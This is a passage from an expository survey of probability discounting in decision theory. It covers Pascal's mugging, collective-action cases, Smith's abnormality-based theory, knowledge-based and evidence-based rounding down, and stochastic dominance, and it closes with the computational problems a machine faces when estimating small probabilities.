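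Fanatical verdicts can return quickly in Pascal's mugging. If six muggers made Pascal the same offer and their chances of delivering were independent, the probability that at least one would deliver would be about 6 in 10 quadrillion, above Monton's threshold of about 5 in 10 quadrillion. Tail discounting would then value paying all six at about 94 happy days, after subtracting the cost of six wallets. A discounter can reasonably deny that the chances are independent, because all six offers depend on whether such magic exists. Kosonen argues similarly that if a googolplex of people each faced the mugging, the chance that any of them would be rewarded would still be tiny, because if one of them is wrong to hope for a reward, they probably all are.

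Judging choices together also pushes a discounter towards expected utility. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people, when considering a long series of decisions, would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. If the whole series should guide each choice, this preference favours maximizing expected value over risk-averse alternatives. The argument fits the decorator's job well but has less force for the mugging, because even a lifetime of independent offers of that kind would almost certainly yield nothing. A discounter could therefore accept Zhao's reasoning for everyday risks and still ignore the mugger.

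A group of choices can also be too large. *A new defence of probability discounting* (Mintz-Woo 2016) considers Simon Caney's claim that actions with a high probability of violating human rights are as impermissible as actions certain to do so. Caney applies this to climate change, but one person's emissions hardly affect the probability of any violation, so the claim has to be about emitting as a social practice. Mintz-Woo argues that driving would fail the same test. Judging whole practices also leaves no way to distinguish an act that adds a tiny risk for a large benefit from one that adds a larger risk for a small benefit. Mintz-Woo instead multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, and calls this "probability discounting", although it ignores no outcomes. Someone who groups the decorator's 1,000 holes similarly needs to weight outcomes by probability, because a few of those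 holes may be worth drilling.

### A shot into the air

The same accumulation can happen across people. In Kosonen's *Celebratory Gunfire* case, someone fires into the air above a crowd, and everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement. The falling bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person, but it will probably hit somebody.

For example, suppose 20,000 people are present and the bullet has a 0.9 chance of hitting one of them, with everyone equally at risk. Each person's risk is about 1 in 22,000. The excitement has a value of 1 for each person, and being hit has a value of −100,000.

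| | For each person | For the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | −3.5 | −70,000 |
| Tail discounting, t = 1/15,000 | 1 | about −70,000 |

The expected utilities agree, since 20,000 × −3.5 = −70,000. Under tail discounting, the shot is better for every person but much worse for the crowd. This conflicts with *Ex Ante Pareto*, the principle that a prospect that is at least as good for everyone and better for some is better overall. Kosonen concludes that discounters should reject the principle, since they would otherwise have to allow arbitrarily severe harms in return for trivial benefits.

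Elsewhere Kosonen uses this conflict to answer an argument for the *Repugnant Conclusion*, the claim that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Jacob Nebel starts from the premise that each person would be better off with a guaranteed mediocre life than with a tiny chance of an excellent one. He then uses Ex Ante Pareto to extend the argument from each person to the whole population. A discounter can accept the premise about individuals but reject that step.

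Barrington objects that this defence leads to a worse conclusion. If discounters also hold that some number of great lives is better than any number of mediocre ones, Barrington argues, they must prefer near-certain hell for arbitrarily many people to near-certain heaven for arbitrarily many people.

### One asteroid and many crews

In the crowd example, one person decides and many bear the risk. When many people decide, discounting can lead each of them to do nothing about a disaster they could prevent together. Kosonen describes an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Trying is a small burden for each system's crew, and each has only a tiny chance of success.

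If 100,000 crews each have an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of saving the Earth, the probability that at least one succeeds is above 99 percent. But if each crew uses state discounting with a threshold of 1 in 15,000, it ignores the state in which its own attempt saves the Earth. In the other states, trying has only downsides, so no crew tries. Derek Parfit called a case an *Each-We Dilemma* when each person does better by a theory's standards but the group does worse by them.

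Tail discounting usually avoids this dilemma if the crews count the total outcome. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the asteroid will miss anyway. The probability of survival is then already above the threshold, so the increase from one more attempt counts in full. Under the baseline version, which measures only the difference each crew makes, they should all still do nothing. Kosonen's variant for naive discounting has many asteroids, each very unlikely to hit, and each crew can target only one. Each crew ignores its own asteroid, and one of the asteroids probably hits.

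Discounters could answer that people should consider whether *everyone together* has a large enough chance of making a difference, a principle Kosonen calls *Collective Difference-Making*. Following it could mean lowering the threshold until the dilemma disappears, or reasoning as if one person faced all the crews' choices in turn. The second approach extends Nicholas Smith and Monton's reply from one person to many.

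Kosonen reviews several ways to justify the principle. The philosopher Julia Nefsky holds that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it, as long as the result is still open and depends partly on how many people act. Under *evidential decision theory*, people should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that they choose it. If the crews think alike, one crew's decision to try is evidence that the others will try too, so the chance of success given that decision may be high. This reasoning doesn't help a crew whose decision is only weak evidence of what the others will do.

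The principle also has to specify whose choices count together. In another of Kosonen's cases, a separate asteroid is heading for each of many planets, and each planet has a crew with one defence system and a tiny chance of success. If each crew considers only its own planet, none of them tries, and probably every planet is lost. If they count all the planets, they all try, and at least one planet will probably survive. But then whether a crew should try depends on how many crews exist in places it can't affect. A crew should do nothing if it has the only defence system in the universe, but should try, with the same chance of success, if enough others face the same choice. A crew that doesn't know how many others there are can't apply the principle.

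Kosonen uses this dilemma to defend longtermism against discounting. If Collective Difference-Making is plausible, the donor who could lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion should consider what all donors can do together. If the principle is implausible, discounting leads to dilemmas like the asteroid case and is implausible too. The argument still depends on the threshold. Kosonen expects a billion dollars to reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's, so someone who uses Buffon's threshold could ignore even the combined effect.

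### Which problems other theories share

Like cutoffs, Buchak's risk-weighted theory violates Independence, which allows it to explain the Allais paradox. With the utilities and risk function used earlier, r(p) = p², the sure $1 million was worth slightly more than the gamble on $5 million. Replacing a 0.89 chance of $1 million with nothing in both options turns the first into a 0.11 chance of $1 million, worth 0.0121, and the second into a 0.10 chance of $5 million, worth 0.02, so the preference reverses. An exploiter can set up a money pump against these preferences too.

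Buchak's view differs from discounting in how bad the reversals can be. With the same risk function, the mixture of A and C is worth 0.96 and the mixture of B and C about −19,900, so Buchak's agent makes the right choice in Kosonen's example. Whenever r is strictly increasing, the worst 1 percent of a prospect has some positive weight, and a large enough loss there will outweigh a small gain elsewhere. Under a cutoff, no finite loss is large enough. Giving the tails infinitesimal weight, as Beckstead and Thomas suggest, does not change this. Kosonen therefore thinks that people who give up Independence because of the Allais paradox can defend themselves with resolute choice, but discounters can't.

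Stefánsson and Bradley, in *How Valuable are Chances?*, argue that rationality does not require Linearity, which Independence is meant to secure. They describe Linearity as the centrepiece of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Money-pump arguments are also disputed. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and saint Petersburg*, describe agents who are vulnerable to a money pump although their preferences have no obvious defect. They conclude that if remedies such as binding oneself in advance fail, money-pump arguments are invalid. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that the closely related Dutch book argument has no force in infinite cases. This does little to help a discounter, since Kosonen's pump needs only two offers and a handful of outcomes.

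Other theories also produce conflicts between individuals and groups. Kosonen shows that expected utility theory violates Ex Ante Pareto if utility has an upper limit and the value of a population is the sum of its members' well-being. Risk-weighted theory can violate it in the opposite direction from discounting. Suppose that being hit in the celebration example is worth −15,000 instead of −100,000. With r(p) = p², the shot is worth about −0.35 to each person but 5,150 to the crowd, so it is worse for everyone but better overall. Only the discounter has to accept that the shot is better for each person however terrible the injury is.

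By contrast, only some cutoffs have a sudden jump at the threshold, which an exploiter can profit from. Under naive or stochastic discounting with a threshold of 0.01, an agent would pay 50 to exchange a 0.0099999 chance of 10,000 for a 0.01 chance, although this adds only 0.001 to expected utility. Kosonen considers this less serious than the money pump for violating Independence, because the agent at least gets a slightly better chance for the money. Such trades cost the agent less under tail discounting, because it has no jump.

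## Repairs that do not use a probability cutoff

All the discounting rules discussed so far compare a probability with a threshold. Some philosophers have proposed other ways to decide what to ignore, based on how abnormal a possibility is, what the agent knows, how precise the evidence is, or stochastic dominance alone.

### Ranking possibilities by how abnormal they are

Naive discounting uses probability both to choose which outcomes to count and to weight them. Martin Smith uses probability only for the weights, and chooses which outcomes to count by how abnormal they are. He calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation if it happened, given the agent's evidence. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, that is abnormal because there must be an explanation, such as a breakdown. If a poker opponent has a better hand than three of a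 kind, that is rare but not abnormal, because it needs no explanation beyond bad luck.

Smith gives each proposition X a rank, ab(X), which is a whole number from 0 upward or infinity. The most normal propositions have rank 0. The ranks follow three axioms:

- ab(W) = 0, where W covers every possibility.
- ab(∅) = ∞, where ∅ is a contradiction.
- ab(X or Y) is the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y).

The third axiom is justified because explaining either X or Y is enough to explain why "X or Y" is true, so the disjunction needs only as much explanation as its less abnormal part. The abnormality of an outcome O given an action A is ab(O and A) − ab(A).

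The agent chooses a threshold k, drops every outcome whose rank given the action is above k, rescales the remaining probabilities and then maximizes expected utility. Smith calls this *normic de minimis expected utility theory*. "Normic" refers to normality, and a *de minimis* risk is one small enough to ignore.

The third axiom prevents an agent from ignoring every outcome, however finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose O₁, …, Oₙ are all the outcomes an action could have. One of them must occur if the agent performs the action, so "O₁ or … or Oₙ" has rank 0 given the action. Since that rank is the smallest of the individual ranks, at least one outcome has rank 0, and the agent always takes it into account. If every listed outcome has a positive probability, the action has a defined value.

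In the pile of 10 million pills, naive discounting dropped every outcome once the agent listed each pill separately. But if someone picks a pill at random, picking one needs no more explanation than picking another, so all the picks are equally normal. One of them must happen, so they all have rank 0 and the ten poisonous pills count.

Whether the householder can ignore the danger of drilling into the wall depends on their evidence. If they know only that 1 in 10,000 houses nearby has asbestos, finding some would arguably need no special explanation. They then can't ignore the danger, and drilling is worth −1.0001 however many colours they list. If an inspector had tested the wall and found no asbestos, its presence would need an explanation, such as a faulty test. The householder could then ignore both colours, whether or not they listed them separately.

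### Merging a normal and an abnormal outcome

Splitting can still change the verdict if an outcome has both normal and abnormal parts. Suppose the inspector tested only for blue asbestos. After the test, each colour has a probability of 1 in 20,000, but only the blue kind would need a special explanation. The harm is −15,000 for either colour.

| List of outcomes | What the agent drops | Value of drilling |
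|---|---|---|
| "Asbestos" as one outcome | nothing | 0.9999 − 0.0001 × 15,000 = −0.5001 |
| Blue and brown separately | blue | (0.9999 − 0.00005 × 15,000)/0.99995 ≈ 0.25 |

With the first list, the outcome "asbestos" is only as abnormal as brown asbestos, so the agent also counts blue asbestos and does not drill into the wall, whereas with the second list the agent drills.

Smith concedes that the theory is not fully description-invariant but proves that its verdicts stop changing once outcomes are divided finely enough. The agent first divides the outcomes until none mixes possibilities of different ranks. Any further piece of an outcome then has the same rank as the whole, so the agent keeps all the pieces or drops them all. Splitting the outcomes it keeps doesn't affect the result, for the same reason that it doesn't affect expected utility. In the example, the stable value is 0.25.

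This supports the advice to use the most detailed list, although doing so made naive discounting fail. Smith's 2025 paper contrasts this stability with Lee-Stronach's relative threshold, which never becomes stable in this way.

### The death lottery

Smith also objects to probability cutoffs for a reason that doesn't depend on splitting. In a *death lottery*, someone draws a ticket from a barrel with one marked ticket and many blank ones. If they draw the marked ticket, an innocent person is put to death. Smith would drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend, despite the small risk of a fatal accident, but would not run a death lottery to get them, however many tickets were in the barrel.

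Suppose the drive has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone, and the lottery has a billion tickets. With a threshold of 1 in 50 million, a naive discounter ignores both risks. If the lottery also made the painkillers slightly cheaper, the discounter would have to choose the lottery. Under Smith's theory, the driver may ignore the risk of a fatal accident on a short drive because the accident would need an explanation, such as brake failure, but the risk of drawing the marked ticket always counts because that would need none.

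The 2025 paper combines this idea with the view that no number of headaches can outweigh a life. Each outcome has two utilities, one for lives and one for headaches, and the agent compares headaches only if the options are equal on lives. Letting the friend suffer is worth (0, −1). The drive is worth (0, 0) if the agent ignores the possible accident, so the agent may go. Handing over a pill from the pile is worth (−0.000001, 0), which is worse than letting the friend suffer, and would be even if only one pill in a billion were poisonous.

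The drawback is that an agent may choose a drive that is ten times as likely to kill someone as the lottery. Smith accepts this because he thinks probability and abnormality are both legitimate measures of risk. Anyone who cares only about how likely people are to die will see this as a mistake.

Smith's reasoning about lotteries also seems to apply to the St Petersburg game. If someone tosses a fair coin n times, one of the 2ⁿ possible sequences must occur. If the sequences are all equally normal, they all have rank 0, including n tails in a row. The player then can't ignore any of the prizes, so the game still has infinite value.

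More generally, the theory counts every ticket in a fair lottery, so a lottery with N tickets and one prize worth more than N × u is worth more than a sure thing worth u, however large N is. The theory therefore allows an agent to ignore the mugger but is reckless about fair lotteries.

Someone might reply that a hundred tails in a row would need an explanation because it would suggest a trick coin, but they would then have to explain why other equally improbable sequences don't need one. The sequences can't all be abnormal, since one of them must occur. A more modest reply is that a casino paying out a quadrillion units would need an explanation, which might let a player ignore the largest prizes in a real game.

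### Abnormal events can be likely

The third axiom solves the splitting problem but creates another problem. Smith describes a damaged building whose roof rests on 20 supports and will collapse if any one of them fails. Each support has passed careful tests, so its failure would be abnormal. Under the third axiom, "at least one support fails" is exactly as abnormal as the least abnormal single failure, so a prospective resident may be allowed to ignore the collapse. But if each support has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the roof has an 18 percent chance of collapsing. With 200 such supports, the chance would be 87 percent, but the collapse would have the same abnormality rank.

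It would not help to let people ignore a risk only if it is both abnormal and improbable. As Smith points out, the resident could divide the collapse into so many outcomes that each falls below any given probability threshold. In the 2025 paper, he suggests a more demanding abnormality threshold when the stakes are high, and notes that his theory permits but does not require people to ignore such risks. He still finds the case troubling and leaves it unresolved.

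### Lundgren and Stefánsson's objections

Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson raise three objections to the theory. Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers them using a version of the theory that ranks states instead of outcomes.

Their first objection is that the theory violates statewise dominance. Suppose the third state below is abnormal enough to ignore.

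| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Both options are then worth 1, so the agent may choose B, even though A is better in the third state and equally good in the others. Smith replies that every theory that ignores small risks faces this objection, and that one could accept the result. Alternatively, the agent could break ties by full expected utility, as Kosonen does for state discounting, and would choose A if the third state has a positive probability. Smith's version also avoids a problem with state discounting, which is that adding an option could split a state into parts too improbable to count. If the parts are equally abnormal, the agent keeps or drops them together.

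Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that the theory lets people ignore risks that would be easy to deal with. Diabetes and Addison's disease are treatable, but the theory would let people ignore them because they are abnormal conditions. Smith answers that what matters is how much explanation a condition would need given the evidence, not whether it is medically abnormal. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the possibility of early Lyme disease when booking a trip. If they find a tick bite, having the disease would need less explanation. If they develop a fever and a rash, *not* having it would need more explanation, because something else would have to account for the symptoms. In either case, they may no longer be allowed to ignore the disease.

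The last objection is that the worst dangers may also be the most abnormal, so the theory would let people ignore them. Building materials usually release very little radon, a radioactive gas, so a dangerously high level seems abnormal. Smith replies that a low average does not by itself mean a high level would need an explanation, though it would need one if the materials had already passed a radioactivity test. But he agrees that the theory sometimes permits people to ignore extreme dangers, and thinks it should. For example, he thinks a shopper may choose between grocery shops by distance and price alone, even if the route to one carries a slightly higher chance of hitting a diplomat's car and so indirectly causing a nuclear war.

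These replies make the theory more plausible but leave a lot to judgement. The axioms don't determine how many ranks separate an undetected case of Lyme disease from a collision that starts a war, or where k should lie between them. Smith allows k to vary with context. He also allows people to maximize ordinary expected utility instead, so handing the wallet to a mugger can be rational too.

### Conditioning on what one knows

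Another proposal, *knowledge-based discounting*, is to ignore whatever the agent knows will not happen. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* lists it among the alternatives to fanaticism, and Kosonen has developed the idea with Tomi Francis. Frank Hong has applied a similar theory to the St Petersburg game.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek argues that agents may ignore outlandish possibilities. The paper compares two people who ask for pocket change. One promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. The other is a warlord who promises to release medicine she is withholding, which would save millions of children. Both may be lying, but the warlord could keep her promise without magic.

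Let K be everything the agent knows. The value of a prospect is then

Σ p(o | K) · u(o),

where p(o | K) is the probability of outcome o given K. As long as K does not depend on how anyone lists the outcomes, this is just expected utility with updated probabilities, so it is description-invariant in the same way. This is a stronger result than Smith's, because it holds for every list and not only for sufficiently detailed ones.

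But this rule can also ignore small risks that add up to a large one, because if p(A | K) and p(B | K) are both 1, then p(A and B | K) is also 1. Suppose the decorator with the 1 in 20,000 risk per hole drills 100,000 holes. The chance of at least one release is above 99 percent, but if the decorator knows of each hole that it will be safe, the rule treats the whole job as perfectly safe. If the decorator doesn't know this about any of the holes, then someone drilling a single hole presumably doesn't know it either and can't ignore the risk. If the decorator knows it when drilling one hole but not when drilling many, we again need to decide which choices to group together.

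Fair lotteries present a similar difficulty. If a person knows of each ticket that it will lose, and knows that one will win, K is contradictory and the probabilities are undefined. In the St Petersburg game, a player who knows that the coin will land heads within 50 tosses values the game at 50/(1 − 2⁻⁵⁰), or almost exactly 50 units. But 50 tails in a row is one of about 1.1 quadrillion equally likely sequences, and a player who knows that it won't occur seems to know that each of the others won't occur either. It is also unclear why the player's knowledge should begin at 50 tosses and not 49, so the limits of knowledge may be just as hard to locate as a probability threshold.

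What people can ignore may also depend on the decision they face. Weatherson (2024) argues in *Knowledge* that people can take what they know as given whenever they are deciding what to do. But most people would not bet at odds of a billion to one on much of what they ordinarily claim to know, such as what they had for breakfast. One explanation is that people lose this knowledge when they are offered such a bet. If so, a big enough promise might stop Pascal from knowing that the mugger is lying, because the mugger's offer is also a bet at enormous odds.

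*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) considers knowledge-first decision theory as a response to fanaticism under moral uncertainty, where an unlikely moral theory can dominate someone's choices because the stakes would be so high if it were true. To ignore that theory, the person would have to know it is false. It is harder to establish that a moral theory is false than that a stranger has no magic powers.

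### Rounding down when the evidence is imprecise

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by Hayley Clatterbuck, argues that when people's evidence is too imprecise to distinguish a small probability from zero, they may treat it as zero. Clatterbuck compares this with measuring a board using rulers marked only in centimetres, which may show that the board is between 10 and 11 cm wide but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6 cm. Similarly, evidence that can't distinguish a probability of 0.50001 from 0.5 may not distinguish 0.00001 from 0.

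In Clatterbuck's version of the mugging, a mugger asks for a wallet containing one dollar and promises to pay back a billion dollars tomorrow. The victim thinks the chance of being paid is about 1 in a billion. But a second mugger might offer two billion dollars to anyone who refuses the first. If the chance of that is more than about 1 in 2 billion, the victim should keep the wallet. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether it is, so Clatterbuck thinks it is permissible to ignore both possibilities.

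The argument doesn't apply to the St Petersburg game, because the player knows the exact chance of every prize. Clatterbuck leaves open whether people may round down known chances as well.

Whether splitting a risk causes trouble depends on how the agent rounds. In one of Clatterbuck's examples, a driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident on the way to the grocery store and divides the trip into inches. If the store is 3 miles away, the chance of an accident in any given inch is about 1 in 19 billion. A driver who rounds each of these chances down to zero has no reason to wear a seatbelt.

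Clatterbuck also discusses a proposal from the philosopher Sarah Moss that avoids this. The agent considers every way of assigning probabilities that fits the evidence and picks one to act on. Whichever one the driver picks, the probabilities for the inches must add up to the probability for the whole drive. If good accident statistics show that the total is about 1 in 100,000, the driver can't assign zero to every inch. Similarly, if the householder's evidence fixes the overall risk of asbestos but says nothing about its colour, they can set the probability of blue asbestos to zero only by assigning the whole risk to brown. Whether they should drill then doesn't depend on how the outcomes are listed.

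The agent still has to choose which probabilities to act on. Suppose the evidence puts the chance that a missile will stop an asteroid somewhere between 0 and 1 in 900 million. If stopping the asteroid is worth b and firing costs c, firing is worthwhile when the probability is above c/b, and c/b may lie within that range. Clatterbuck admits that rounding down to zero seems reckless here, and suggests acting on a higher probability because wasting a missile is a much smaller mistake than losing the planet.

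That reasoning might seem to favour paying the mugger too, since losing a wallet is a small mistake compared with missing an enormous reward. Clatterbuck replies that rounding down is more acceptable when there are unlikely possibilities on both sides. The second mugger is a reason to refuse, just as a terrorist who might steal the missile and steer the asteroid towards Earth is a reason not to build it.

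Clatterbuck says that the arbitrariness problem has been "pushed back" but not removed. For example, it is unclear whether someone who is 75 percent confident that a probability is above 1 in 2 billion may still round it down. The agent must also decide which theories about the world to take seriously. A deterministic theory gives many possible events a chance of exactly zero, so someone who always considers such theories might always be allowed to round down.

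### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes that agents need not maximize any kind of expectation. They must reject an option that another available option stochastically dominates, but may choose freely among the rest. For example, the St Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on dominates a sure 2 units, because it never pays less and often pays more. It does not dominate a sure 3, so a player with nothing else at stake may take the 3.

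This seems far too permissive, since it would also let someone choose a sure 1 unit over a 99 percent chance of a million. Tarsney answers that people who care about the total value of the world are uncertain how good the rest of the world is. This *background uncertainty* can make one option dominate another, as it did for the tail discounter.

An example from Kosonen shows how this can happen. One option guarantees one happy life, and the other gives a small chance of many more. Suppose the risky option creates 11 lives with probability 0.1 and otherwise none. A distant planet will have no lives if the risky option would succeed, and otherwise between 1 and 10, each number with probability 0.09. The table shows the chance of reaching different totals.

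| Total number of lives | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 6 | At least 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Risky option | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The risky option is now better by stochastic dominance, although neither option dominates the other without the distant lives.

Tarsney requires the background to be independent of the choice and of what the chosen option yields. Let F(x) be the probability that the background value is x or less. Compare a sure gain of v with a probability p of a larger gain G. The chance that the total is at most x is F(x − v) for the sure gain and (1 − p)F(x) + pF(x − G) for the long shot. For the long shot to dominate, its chance of such a low total must never be the higher one, so for every x

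F(x) − F(x − v) ≤ p[F(x) − F(x − G)].

The left side is the probability that the background falls in a particular interval of width v, and the right side is at most p. So if any interval of width v contains the background with a probability above p, the agent may refuse the long shot, however large G is. This replaces the fixed threshold with one that depends on the agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world and on the size of the sure gain.

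For example, suppose the background follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale, s, measures how spread out it is. The long shot then dominates when

p(1 − e^(−G/s)) ≥ 1 − e^(−v/s).

Each long shot in the next table has an expected value of 2, and the alternative is a sure 1.

| Long shot | Scale at which the agent must take it |
|---|---|
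| 0.1 chance of 20 | about 12 |
| 0.001 chance of 2,000 | about 1,250 |
| 1 in a billion chance of 2 billion | about 1.25 billion |

An agent with a background scale of 10,000 must therefore accept the first two but may refuse the third. Tarsney wants this distinction between ordinary gambles and ones like Pascal's mugging. He thinks people should be free to decline extreme long shots, but he doesn't think it is irrational to take them.

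Stochastic dominance depends only on the chance of reaching each total, so splitting outcomes or states into equally good parts makes no difference. Leaving out the background, which is the value of everything the agent's choice can't affect, does make a difference, but it changes the possible totals and not just their description. The agent doesn't have to choose a threshold, but does need to estimate how uncertain they are about the background. Someone who cares only about their own life may have so little background uncertainty that the theory requires almost nothing of them.

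Remote facts can change what someone ought to do, as they can under tail discounting. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) includes events in ancient Egypt among these facts. If historical research reduced the background scale in the example above from 2,000 to 1,000, the agent would be required to take the 0.001 chance of 2,000 before the research but free to refuse it afterwards.

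## What an artificial agent would have to compute

The rules discussed so far take the probabilities as given. A machine following one of them would have only estimates from an incomplete and partly wrong model of the world, and some of the rules work much better with such estimates than others do.

A threshold might seem to make the machine's job easier, because it can stop thinking about anything that falls below. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that it doesn't. (They raised the objections to Martin Smith's theory described earlier in a later paper, *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023).)

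### Thresholds and the size of the group

Lundgren and Stefánsson first point out that no single threshold suits groups of every size. Some writers have proposed ignoring any risk of death below 1 in 10,000. If 100 people each run a risk just under that, probably nobody dies, but if all 8 billion people alive run it, about 800,000 die. The philosopher Martin Peterson wrote that no one seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion is negligible. In a population of 10²⁰, that risk would kill about 100 million people.

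The threshold therefore has to depend on the context, which someone has to define. Suppose a new chemical gives each person a 1 in a million chance of dying. In a district of 10,000 people, the chance of even one death is about 1 percent, so each district might reasonably ignore it. If every district in a country of 100 million people did this, together they would ignore about 100 deaths. A regulator who applies the threshold to the whole country instead also has to consider future generations and the other chemicals that companies will introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that anyone using a threshold either ignores deaths that are practically certain or needs information that no ordinary decision-maker has.

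A fleet of delivery robots could repeat the decorator's mistake. If each robot ignores a 1 in 2 million risk of an accident per trip, a fleet that makes 10 million trips a day will average about five accidents a day that no robot took into account. The manufacturer could lower the threshold to match its own number of trips, but it doesn't know what other companies' robots are doing. Robots that maximize expected utility don't need this information, because their separate calculations add up correctly.

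### Borderline probabilities

Even when the context is settled, a machine has to determine whether a probability is above or below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.01, and an action gains 1 unit unless it causes an accident, which has probability p and loses 1,000 units.

| p | Naive discounting | Tail discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0099 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0100 | −9.01 | 1 |
| 0.0101 | −9.11 | 0.90 |

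Under naive discounting, the value drops by about 10 units at the threshold. Suppose the machine can estimate p to any precision by running its model for longer, but every estimate has some margin of error. If p is 0.0099, the machine will eventually determine that p is below the threshold. If p is exactly 0.01, the margin of error always includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the machine never determines whether to count the accident. Stochastic discounting has the same problem. The problem doesn't arise for dice, because the machine can compute their probabilities as exact fractions, but real accident rates don't come as exact fractions.

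Tail discounting has no such jump, as the asbestos case showed, and an error of 0.0001 in p changes the value in this example by at most about 0.1. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general result of this kind for a family of weighted averages that includes tail discounting. As before, lay the outcomes of X and Y out from worst to best along a line of length 1, and let W be the average difference between their utilities at the same point on the line. Then

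|TD(X) − TD(Y)| ≤ W/(1 − 2t).

Statisticians use trimmed means for a related reason, which is that a few wild values at the ends can't move them far. Suppose the machine's estimate of the chance of getting u or worse is wrong by at most ε for every u, and ε is less than t. The error in the tail-discounted value is then at most

ε · [q(1 − t + ε) − q(t − ε)]/(1 − 2t),

where q(z) is the true utility at point z on the line. A jackpot with a probability below t − ε doesn't appear in this formula, so its size makes no difference. A jackpot with a probability close to t does appear. If it is worth a billion units and its probability is just above the threshold, an error of one in a million changes the prospect's value by about 1,000 units. The machine can always get a good enough estimate, but larger jackpots require more precise ones.

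### Ties

Tail discounting also needs full expected utility to break ties. In an example from Lundgren and Stefánsson, a risk analyst compares two paints for a playground. They are identical except that one contains a chemical that slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the paints tie, and only the tie-breaker favours the safer one.

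To use the tie-breaker, the machine has to establish that two values are exactly equal. Better estimates can never establish this, although they can show that two values differ once their margins of error stop overlapping.

The machine could treat two values as tied whenever they are within, say, 0.01 of each other, but this can produce a cycle.

| | Tail-discounted value | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
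| A | 5.000 | 9 |
| B | 5.008 | 8 |
| C | 5.016 | 7 |

A and B tie, so the machine prefers A for its higher expected utility. B and C tie, so it prefers B to C for the same reason. But C's value is 0.016 higher than A's, so it prefers C to A. Rounding every value to the nearest hundredth would prevent the cycle, but the borderline problem would return, because the machine would have to find out whether a value is above or below 5.005.

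In *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) study machines that plan with the cumulative weights of Tversky and Kahneman's theory. They consider it infeasible to compute exact values, so their algorithm only has to decide whether a plan's value is above v + ε or below v − ε, for a given target v and margin ε, and can leave values in between undecided.

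A tail discounter can choose the safer paint without detecting a tie. It can remove dominated options before calculating any values, and this can't conflict with the rule because raising utilities never lowers a prospect's tail-discounted value. The agent only has to check that the safer paint is at least as good in every state and better in one. In other near-ties it could choose either option, since any loss in tail-discounted value would be no larger than the error in the estimates.

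### How many samples a threshold needs

Machines often estimate probabilities by simulating the same choice many times. According to an inequality named after the statisticians Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz, n independent simulations put the estimated chance of getting u or worse within ε of the truth for every u at once, except with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). For an error of 0.001 with 95 percent confidence, the machine needs

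n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.001²) ≈ 1.84 million

simulations. This is no help with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, because the permitted error is ten times the threshold.

The inequality allows the same error across the whole distribution, but a discounter mainly needs accuracy in its tails. The chance that an event of probability p never occurs in n simulations is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5 percent at about 3/p simulations. Estimating p to within 10 percent of its true value, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 384/p simulations.

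| Probability of the event | Simulations to see it once | Simulations to estimate it within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 30,000 | 3.8 million |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 434,000 | 56 million |
| 2⁻⁵⁰ (50 tails in a row) | 3.4 quadrillion | 430 quadrillion |

At a billion simulations a second, the two numbers of trials in the last row would take about 39 days and 14 years to simulate. No machine could run that many trials in the real world.

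A machine that runs far fewer than 1/t simulations will ignore many rare events anyway, because they never come up. Suppose it simulates drilling into the householder's wall 1,000 times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing asbestos and a threshold of 1 in 15,000. The true tail-discounted value of drilling is about 0.33. In about 90 percent of runs, no asbestos appears and drilling seems to be worth 1. In the rest, asbestos appears at least once, so it looks at least ten times as likely as it is, and drilling seems to be worth −17.7 or less. The number of simulations therefore sets the machine's cutoff, and chance determines which rare events it counts.

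An agent can avoid the sampling problem by calculating small probabilities directly. For example, it can work out without simulation that the chance of 50 tails in a row is 2⁻⁵⁰. But this assumes a fair coin. If there is a 1 in a million chance that the coin has two tails, the chance of 50 tails in a row is also about 1 in a million, far above Monton's threshold. An agent with a very low threshold therefore has to estimate how likely its model is to be wrong.

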